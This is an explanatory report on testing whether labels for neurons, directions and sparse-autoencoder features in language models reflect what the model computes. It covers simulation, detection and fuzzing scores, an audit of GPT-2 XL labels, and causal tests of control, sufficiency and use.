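# Testing whether explanations of neurons and internal representations are faithful to what a model computes

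## What an explanation of a neuron or internal representation claims

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, and the network usually works without anyone knowing how. Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to find out. One of its most common methods is to give a small part of a network, often a single neuron, a short description such as "days of the week" or "years".

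Descriptions of neurons are now easy to produce. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with machine-written descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2, though the vast majority were poor by OpenAI's own scoring. Finding out whether a description is true of the network is harder, and has to begin with establishing what the description means, because "this neuron is about years" can mean at least four different things.

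### Neurons, directions and features

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this list and adds its result back. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication called the unembedding turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

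The neurons are in the MLPs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Each neuron computes a new activation at every token, so it has ten activations for a ten-token sentence.

Researchers explain other things besides neurons. A direction is a fixed list of numbers $v$, as long as the internal state $h$ at some layer. The product $v \cdot h$ (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how far the state points that way. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a one in a single place and zeros everywhere else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that finds useful directions automatically. Its encoder $f$ turns $h$ into a much longer list $z = f(h)$, most of whose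 entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where each column of the matrix $D$ is a direction and $b$ is a constant offset. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - b - D f(h)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

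The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises codes $z$ with too many or too large entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ is a feature with its own activation at every token. Neither term favours features that a person could name, so an SAE feature needs a label and a test of that label, just as a neuron does.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" to mean any part of a network whose activation is a single number computed from the input, such as a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature.

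### How a unit gets its label

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the unit's activations, and pick out the passages where they are highest, often with a few where they are weaker. They then show these passages to an "explainer" and ask what the passages have in common. The explainer used to be a person, but since OpenAI's project it has usually been a second language model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to millions of SAE features.

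One neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, received the label "years, specifically four-digit years" in this way, and this report uses it as a running example. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the label on new sentences in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The neuron fired on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, but not on "2003" in a sentence about re-entry. It also fired in a sentence that contained no year, about revamping a website. The label is therefore partly right, but it covers some inputs that don't make the neuron fire and leaves out others that do.

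The recipe makes both errors more likely. An explainer that sees mostly the highest activations learns little about the inputs on which the unit is weakly active or silent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit, and that researchers have dismissed some features as "dead" because nothing in the data activated them. Gur-Arieh's group later found inputs that activated some of these features in the Gemma-2 models.

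Labels written in ordinary language can also be too vague to test. Another of the GPT-2 labels is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations, and a label as loose as "pizza and related food items" is compatible with almost any result. They propose treating a label $E$ as a set of strings, so that "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and phrases such as "the year before 2002". The label is then correct for a neuron if, for every test string $q$, the activation $a(q)$ is above zero exactly when $q$ belongs to the set. This standard is strict, and someone still has to decide which strings belong in the set, but it makes it possible to show that a label is wrong.

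### Why one neuron may fire on unrelated things

The website sentence may be the result of a polysemantic neuron, one that fires on several unrelated concepts, rather than a bad explainer. Many neurons are polysemantic, and the leading account of why is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this in small networks trained on artificial data, and reports that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match one clean feature.

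One of those toy networks, which has five features but only two dimensions, shows how this can happen. Suppose the five directions lie evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with "years" pointing along the axis of the first neuron. That neuron's activation is 1 when a year is present, but it is also $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ when either neighbouring concept is present, although neither has anything to do with years. A threshold just above 0.31 removes this interference, provided that the two neighbours never occur together. If they do, their contributions add up to 0.62, which passes the threshold even when no year is present. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

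Turning the axes by 36 degrees puts the neuron midway between two concepts, and it fires at 0.81 on each. The five directions are still in place, so the network has lost nothing, but no single label fits the neuron any more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the general point that the coordinate axes come from the architecture and the feature directions come from training, and the two need not match.

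*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to break each neuron's draft explanation into separate conditions, then grouped the conditions by meaning. The average was about 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts are rough because they depend on the clustering and on how the language model words its conditions, which may also account for part of the gap between the models. Still, a single label for a neuron with five such groups will be incomplete even if it is right about one of them.

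SAEs are the usual response. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with the aim that each would stand for one thing. This has worked only partly. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe features that split one concept among them, and specialised features that absorb part of a broader feature. For example, a "years" feature may stay at zero on "1066" because a "medieval dates" feature has taken over that case, so the zero does not show that the model missed the year. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, so a label on one direction describes only part of such a feature.

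### Convincing is not the same as true

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output. For example, "years" is a very plausible explanation of a neuron if a reader sees ten passages in which the neuron fires and all of them contain a year, but this is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the explanation method selected those passages.

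Plausibility and faithfulness don't guarantee each other, and a plausible explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about cases like a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

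They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. A few words can only approximate a computation involving many numbers, so a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation fails. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which inputs. For example, "years" might describe a neuron well in news articles but badly in computer code, and that could still be good enough for a researcher who only works with news articles.

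### What activates a unit, and what the unit does

The recipe described above is based only on inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues define the aim of an input-side explanation as a readable approximation of the function from the input $x$ to the unit's activation. Even a perfect approximation would not show how the model uses that activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely at the next token or add one to a running count of sentences, and its activations would be the same in either case.

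An output-side explanation describes the unit's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find this effect in one of two ways. They multiply a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and read off the tokens whose scores it raises most, or they amplify the feature while the model runs and record which scores change. Input-side and output-side explanations of the same feature can differ widely. For example, one of their features activates on passages about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for "war" in the sense of trade wars and bidding wars, which would not have been clear from either one alone.

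In experiments on four language models, labels written from activating passages were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, and labels written from output tokens were generally better at identifying its effect on generated text, often by wide margins. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall. For the "years" neuron, "fires on four-digit years" and "makes the model more likely to write a year" are therefore separate claims, since a neuron that fires on years might instead raise the probability of past-tense verbs.

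### Encoded and used

Even a unit that tracks years perfectly may not affect the output. An activation encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from it. The model uses the concept if its output depends on the concept through that activation. Researchers usually look for encoded information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict, say, the tense of a verb from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether later layers use it.

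Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested separately whether neurons encode grammatical information and whether the model uses it. They studied multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 numbers per layer, which they call neurons. They used three methods to rank the neurons by their importance for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. In the first test, a probe predicted the attribute from the top-ranked neurons alone. In the second, they shifted the values of those neurons towards another value of the attribute and checked whether the model's word changed to match, for example from "makes" to "made".

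Different rankings did best in the two tests. A ranking from a statistical model of the activations picked out the best small sets of neurons for the probes, but it mostly came last in the second test. A much cruder ranking, by the difference between a neuron's average values for the different labels, usually did worse in the probing test, but in most cases it was the best at finding neurons that changed the word. The information that neurons encoded therefore overlapped only partly with the information the model used. In most settings, the researchers could also set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without altering the output. The model may still use those neurons, since others may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

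### Four claims about one unit

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) turn these distinctions into four claims, which they call association, control, sufficiency and use. We can apply them to the "years" unit using two prompts. A competent model completes "The year after 1959 is" with a year and "The month after June is" with a month.

| Claim | Meaning for the "years" unit | Evidence that would support it |
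|---|---|---|
| Association | The unit's activation tracks the presence of years. | On new text, activations are high on years and low elsewhere. |
| Control | Editing the activation changes whether the model produces a year. | Forcing the unit to a high value makes years more frequent in the output. |
| Sufficiency | The value that the unit naturally takes on year prompts is enough to bring about a year. | With the unit's value copied from the year prompt, the month prompt yields a year. |
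| Use | The model's own production of years depends on the unit. | With the unit's value copied from the month prompt, the year prompt no longer yields a year; or, after damage earlier in the network, restoring the unit alone brings the year back. |

The behaviour being tested has to fit the label. Huang and colleagues propose a harder exchange, in which the model processes "The year after 2023 is" with the unit's value from "The year after 2000 is" and should answer 2001. This tests whether the unit encodes which year the prompt mentions. A unit that fires equally on every year would fail, because its value is the same in both prompts, even though "years" could be a good description of it.

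A unit's association with a concept does not show that the unit controls the model's behaviour. A unit can fire on every mention of a year while later layers give its signal almost no weight, or while a dozen other units carry the same signal. Huang and colleagues swapped the activations of GPT-2 XL neurons between prompts and found no task on which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the way its label predicted.

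Control also fails to establish sufficiency because researchers can push a unit much further than any text does. Che and Li examined a published SAE feature in the model Gemma 2 2B-IT that is more active on names unfamiliar to the model. Steering with the feature, by adding its direction to the model's state at large strength, raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature to chosen values at a single token. A value beyond anything seen on ordinary inputs raised the share by 12 percentage points, while a value near the top of the feature's natural range raised it by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The model is sensitive to the feature at extreme values, but the values that occur in practice do almost nothing by themselves. Similarly, a "years" unit that makes the model output many dates when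 turned up tenfold may have almost no effect by itself at the values it takes on ordinary text.

Sufficiency and use can also differ. Che and Li score each by the share of a natural difference in behaviour that it accounts for, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means all of it. In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a direction that separates known from unknown names scored 0.89 for sufficiency and only 0.26 for use, while the corresponding direction in Gemma scored 0.27 and 0.61. So the last claim in the table does not imply the others, even though each claim sounds stronger than the one above it. A unit can be one of several parts that the model needs, in which case removing it impairs the behaviour but installing it alone has little effect.

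Low scores for use also call for some caution. If a network has redundant pathways, removing one that it uses may change nothing, the same problem that made the 400 silent neurons hard to interpret. An intervention can also make an unused pathway look used. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit produced exactly the expected answer through a pathway that was dormant until the researchers intervened.

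### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can look up what the "years" unit represents, because training an ordinary model adjusts its weights to predict text and leaves no record of what any unit stands for. Asking experts doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train or grade against. The right answers to the model's task can't be used instead, since the model may reach a right answer in an unexpected way, and its wrong answers need explaining just as much.

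Researchers can test their methods on artificial data or whole networks that they build to have a known correct explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish synthetic studies, where researchers can compare an SAE's features with the ones that generated the data, from studies of real language models, where they have to validate each interpretation by other means.

Researchers can test a label by deriving a prediction from it and checking whether the prediction holds. If the unit stands for years, it should fire on 2003. If the model uses the unit, replacing its value should disturb the answer about 1959. A failed prediction is evidence against the label, or sometimes against the way the researcher spelled it out. A successful prediction doesn't rule out other labels that predict the same result. For example, "four-digit numbers that begin with 19 or 20" would pass most of the same tests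 as "years". Telling the two apart requires an input that fits only one of them, such as a price of $1,999 or the year 1066.

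## Testing whether an explanation predicts when a unit is active

If "years" is the right description of a unit, a reader who knows only that label should be able to predict when the unit fires. In most tests of neuron labels, a language model called the judge receives the label without the activations and has to predict something about the unit. The four common versions of this test differ mainly in what the judge is shown.

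| Test | What the judge receives | What stays hidden | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and some passages | All activations | Predict the activation at every token |
| Detection | The label and some passages | Whether the unit fires in each passage, and where | Pick the passages in which the unit fires |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marks sit on the tokens where the unit fires | Pick the correctly marked passages |
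| New inputs | The label alone | All activations and all text from the original search | Write passages that should make the unit fire |

### Simulation

Simulation comes from the 2023 project in which Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. From 60,000 random 64-token excerpts, GPT-4 received the five in which the neuron had its highest activation on any single token. Each excerpt was a list of tokens with their activations. For neurons active on fewer than 20% of tokens, a modified prompt included only the non-zero activations (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026), which avoided long runs of zeros.

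GPT-4 then played a second part, the "simulator". It received the label and new excerpts, and predicted an activation $\hat a_t$ for every token $t$. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$. OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all the excerpts, according to Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

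Bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, even if every prediction is double the actual activation. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for, so 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.15 to about 2%.

Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain no activation worth predicting. OpenAI therefore used top-and-random sampling, which combines five excerpts from among those that activate the neuron most strongly with five random ones. Most labels still scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, and Chen calculated 0.160 for a sample of 400 neurons from the whole network. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but described most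 of them as not very interesting.

One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that low explanation scores were due to the neurons rather than the explainer. The team started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 label each one, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulated ones. After several rounds, the directions had an average score of 0.718. Evidently, GPT-4 could write a predictive label when a unit had a simple pattern, but most neurons in that layer had no such pattern.

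OpenAI also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring, in which the team replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over tokens. The score is 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as using the constant average does. This score took too much computation to run on every neuron. OpenAI found the plain correlation a reasonable substitute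 and used it for most of the results.

### Detection and fuzzing

A typical SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label mostly has to indicate whether the feature is active at all. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues therefore simplify the task by treating a label as a classifier for whether the feature is active on a given text.

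In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group where the method began, described its set-up in a 2024 blog post. The researchers sort a feature's activating passages by strength into ten equal groups, take five passages from each group, and add twenty random passages in which the feature is inactive. The judge gets the label and a random mix of five passages at a time. Accuracy is usually "balanced", meaning that accuracy on active passages and accuracy on inactive passages are averaged, so guessing scores 0.5.

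Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For a "years" feature, a correct item would mark "1959" in a sentence about Castro, and an incorrect one might mark "power". EleutherAI used seven activating passages per strength group, five with correct marks and two with marks on random inactive tokens.

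Each test misses errors that the other can catch. Detection does not require the judge to know which token activates the feature. In fuzzing, a label that names the right token but omits the context can still score well. For example, if a feature fires on years only in obituaries, the label "years" would let the judge identify the correct marks every time. Detection can expose the missing context, but only if some of the inactive passages contain years.

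Random inactive passages seldom reveal that a label is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random passages contain "stop", so the test rarely catches the error. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". To catch labels that are too broad, researchers can test them on passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction in the SAE's decoder is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 of these harder passages per feature. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and has two language models judge each other's labels.

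Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70B would cost $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing, against $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with people's ratings of how well 81 labels fitted the text, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, EleutherAI's judge mostly failed to reject the incorrectly marked passages, and Chen found that the number of marks alone can reveal the answer.

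### Writing new inputs from the label

A judge can also write its own text. In EleutherAI's version, a language model reads the label and writes ten passages that should activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. Running the network on the passages shows whether the feature activates, so no second model has to apply the label to text it didn't write. The passages also come from outside the corpus that was originally searched, which helps if the label reflects a peculiarity of that corpus.

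Summarize and Score (SASC), a method that Atkinson and Feucht describe, uses a language model to write text that fits a unit's label. The score is the unit's average activation on that text minus its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations of the unit's activation. MAIA, a system for image models, uses GPT-4 to write seven prompts for images that should activate a unit and seven for unrelated images.

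When EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction produced no activating sentences. Some of those labels probably left out necessary context, though the writing model may also have been too weak. Even when the sentences do activate the feature, the label may still be wrong, because a model asked for examples tends to produce the obvious ones. Given the label "the word 'stop'", it might write ten sentences containing "don't stop", all of which activate the feature, and the test would not reveal that "bus stop" does not activate it.

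The most informative inputs would be near misses like the $1,999 price. OpenAI had GPT-4 propose counterexamples to its own labels and revise the labels using the resulting activations, which raised the scores. But EleutherAI said in 2024 that language models were not good at consistently writing text that almost fits a concept.

### An audit of the best-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high simulation score means that a label is right. They audited a random sample of 300 from the about 1,700 OpenAI labels that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the network.

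The audit treats each label $E$ as a set of strings. A label can be wrong because the neuron doesn't fire on a string in the set, or because it fires on a string outside it. The researchers built a group of test sentences for each kind of error. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label, and each was put into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

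Let $Q$ be the test strings for a neuron and $a(q)$ its activation on string $q$, taking the highest value if the string spans several tokens. $T_Q$ is the set of strings that fit the label and also make the neuron fire. The paper then defines:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|T_Q|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in E\}|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|T_Q|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

Precision ($P$) is the share of strings fitting the label that make the neuron fire, and recall ($R$) is the share of strings making the neuron fire that fit the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low if either is low.

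Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. So about a third of the strings that fit a neuron's label did not activate it, and half of the strings that did activate it did not fit the label. For example, the neuron labelled "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and it also fired in a sentence about opening a bakery. The labels still did far better than labels paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of zero.

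Huang and colleagues found that a group of neurons with similar labels fit a concept better than a single neuron did, but mostly because the group had more neurons. The F1 of a linear probe rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with sixteen similarly labeled neurons, while a probe on sixteen random neurons reached 0.69.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so labels that scored 0.95 did no better in the audit than labels that scored 0.8. These scores all lie in a narrow range, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Simulation scores could still be useful for telling a label at 0.8 from one at 0.1. The audit also counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 means the label accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Some of the missing recall may therefore come from weak activations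 that the labels were never meant to cover, although someone who reads the label "color-related words" would be unlikely to guess that restriction.

### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right. The error can only show up if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of the corpus does, the chance of this is

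$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

With "2001" in one excerpt out of a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the label can score a perfect 1. (The example assumes that none of the top excerpts mentions 2001 as well, which real text about the turn of the century often would.)

Even when "2001" does appear, the simulator's score drops only slightly. Suppose the neuron fires once in each top excerpt, equally strongly each time, so that it is active on 5 of the 640 tokens. A simulator that marks those five and also marks one "2001" gets a correlation of 0.91, above OpenAI's threshold of 0.8. In the audit, however, half of the strings that fit the label would be "2001", so precision would be 0.50 and F1 would be 0.67 despite perfect recall.

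Top-and-random sampling is just as likely to miss the opposite error. If a "years" neuron also fires weakly on "revamp", five random excerpts will seldom include that word.

### Labels too vague to test

Reading a label as a set of strings only works if people agree on which strings it includes. Many of GPT-4's labels have the form "a general concept, specifically a narrower one", such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This may mean that the neuron fires only on periods, or that it also fires on question marks but less often. Similarly, the running example, "years, specifically four-digit years", may or may not include "the '90s". Even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether the end points count, though Huang and colleagues decided that they do.

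The same vague label can get different scores for the same neuron, because two language models acting as judges may interpret it differently. Two people could resolve the ambiguity by discussing it, but a model judge settles on one interpretation alone. The phrase "related to" leaves the most room for interpretation. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their audit, so its results apply only to the parts of the labels that were clear enough to test.

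They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English. A rule such as "any four digits beginning with 19 or 20" has a definite answer for every string, but many concepts that people care about have no such rule. Labels from 2026 can still be vague. Liu and colleagues give one for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on parts of brand and domain names, "specifically to maximize distinctiveness, memorability, and brand identity", and no test string could confirm or refute that purpose.

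### Labels that depend on the text searched

A clear label can also be wrong because of the text used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed BERT sentences from several collections and read the ones that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt the label based on it.

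To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. They found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four collections. They also found patterns in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, even though these directions aren't expected to represent anything.

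Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction means nothing. The annotators were also inclined to see patterns, some much more than others. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, with certain words becoming steadily more frequent along them in all four collections, but looking at the top ten sentences was a poor way to identify these directions. The study used one vector per sentence from an older model, so its percentages may not carry over to token-level features in current models, but its advice to check a label on several collections applies to both.

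Which SAE features fire also depends on the text. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in a large SAE never fired. With text closer to the model's training data, that share fell to 1%.

Test results also depend on which passages are chosen from a collection. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out inactive text, but did worse on passages where the feature was weakly active. Labels based on the whole range of activations did better on those passages, although some were too broad to be informative. A test that uses only the passages with the strongest activations would miss this difference and favour the narrow labels.

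### What newer explainers achieve

The audit evaluated labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for the neurons of a 2019 model. Several teams have since tried to produce better labels, at first by changing the prompt. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt and a list of the tokens on which the neuron was most active. This raised the average simulation score of random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

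Switching from neurons to SAE features helped more, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored much higher than labels for neurons. The choice of explainer mattered less once it was reasonably capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as a person, whereas GPT-4's labels in 2023 had been worse than those of humans. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to earlier results. Chance is 0.5, so the labels are clearly informative, but a judge with a typical label still gets about a quarter of the answers wrong. Many of those errors come from low recall, because the labels describe a feature's strongest examples and the test includes weaker ones.

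Other researchers still explain individual neurons but give each one several descriptions. In NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o refine a separate description for each group of conditions that activate a neuron. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o sees the earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the best one is kept. For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the process ended with six descriptions, including plus signs in records of code changes, "#" at the start of Python comments, and unfinished pieces of code. One of the first drafts had said that the neuron fires on words such as "Calculate", but none of the six final descriptions included this.

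Refinement raised the average correlation in every layer tested, by about 0.05 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, for final scores between 0.39 and 0.66. These scores are not comparable with the much lower averages of around 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, because Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, scored separate descriptions for separate patterns, and used a simulator trained for the purpose. Their only numerical baseline is their own method without refinement. The refinement loop also selects candidate descriptions by the same kind of score that the paper reports, so part of the gain may come from choosing wordings that scored well by chance.

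An explanation with several descriptions can also look right more easily. If a neuron counts as explained whenever any one of its descriptions fits, adding a description can raise recall but never lower it, though it may lower precision. One neuron in the paper has three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and any populated place in the world. The third covers nearly everything in the first two. It is also far too broad if the neuron mostly responds to American university towns, as an older method's label for it suggests.

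Another approach is to propose labels freely and discard those that fail a test. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to image classifiers. The method keeps only neurons with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation at least about ten times the median. It crops each neuron's top 20 images to the most active region, groups the crops by similarity, and matches each group to concepts from a fixed list. An image generator then makes new pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron in the classifier ResNet-18, the matching step produced two candidate labels. The activation rate was 98% for "curly dense coat" and 26% for "small round beards", so only the first label was kept.

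In ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this lead is automatic, because Ji and colleagues discard labels that score below the initial average and then recalculate the average from the rest. Without this verification step, the rate was 73%, which is a fairer measure of how good the proposed labels were. Verification also depends on the image generator. For a classifier trained on satellite photographs, which the generator imitates poorly, the rate fell to 75%.

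The activation rate corresponds to precision in Huang and colleagues' sense, since every test picture shows something that the label covers. A neuron that responds to both curly coats and shag carpets would therefore get a perfect score. Detecting its response to carpets requires ordinary images from across the neuron's whole range of activation, and someone to judge whether the label fits each one. Human studies have typically shown raters only the images with the highest activations, partly because of the cost. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 conference paper by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, describes a way to cut the cost of rating the full range by a factor of about 40, by choosing images more efficiently and correcting for unreliable raters.

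## Choosing a measure of agreement between explanation and activity

The choice of score can decide which explanation looks best. If people check an explanation against only the images that activate a neuron most, "animals" can get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to pets. If researchers instead generate new images from the explanation and test the neuron on them, "dogs" can get a perfect score for the same neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues studied this problem by putting the tests from 19 studies into a common form, NeuronEval, and comparing the scoring methods.

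### Two lists of numbers

Each test in this framework compares two lists with one entry per input. The first, $a$, holds the unit's activations. The second, $c$, holds the concept labels, which are 1 where the explanation's concept is present, 0 where it is absent, or a probability in between. In a human study, $c$ can be the share of raters who see the concept in each image. In OpenAI's simulation test, $c$ is the simulator's predicted activations, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

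Most of the formulas need a yes-or-no answer about activity, so researchers count some top fraction of activations, such as 5%, as active. Let $A$ be the set of active inputs and $C$ the set of inputs with the concept. In this notation, the three measures from Huang and colleagues' audit and a fourth, intersection over union (IoU), are:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

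$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|A \cap C|}{|A| + |C|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order. Some papers treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision. Correlation uses the same Pearson formula as the simulation score, with $c$ in place of the simulated activations. It needs no threshold because it uses the unit's activations directly.

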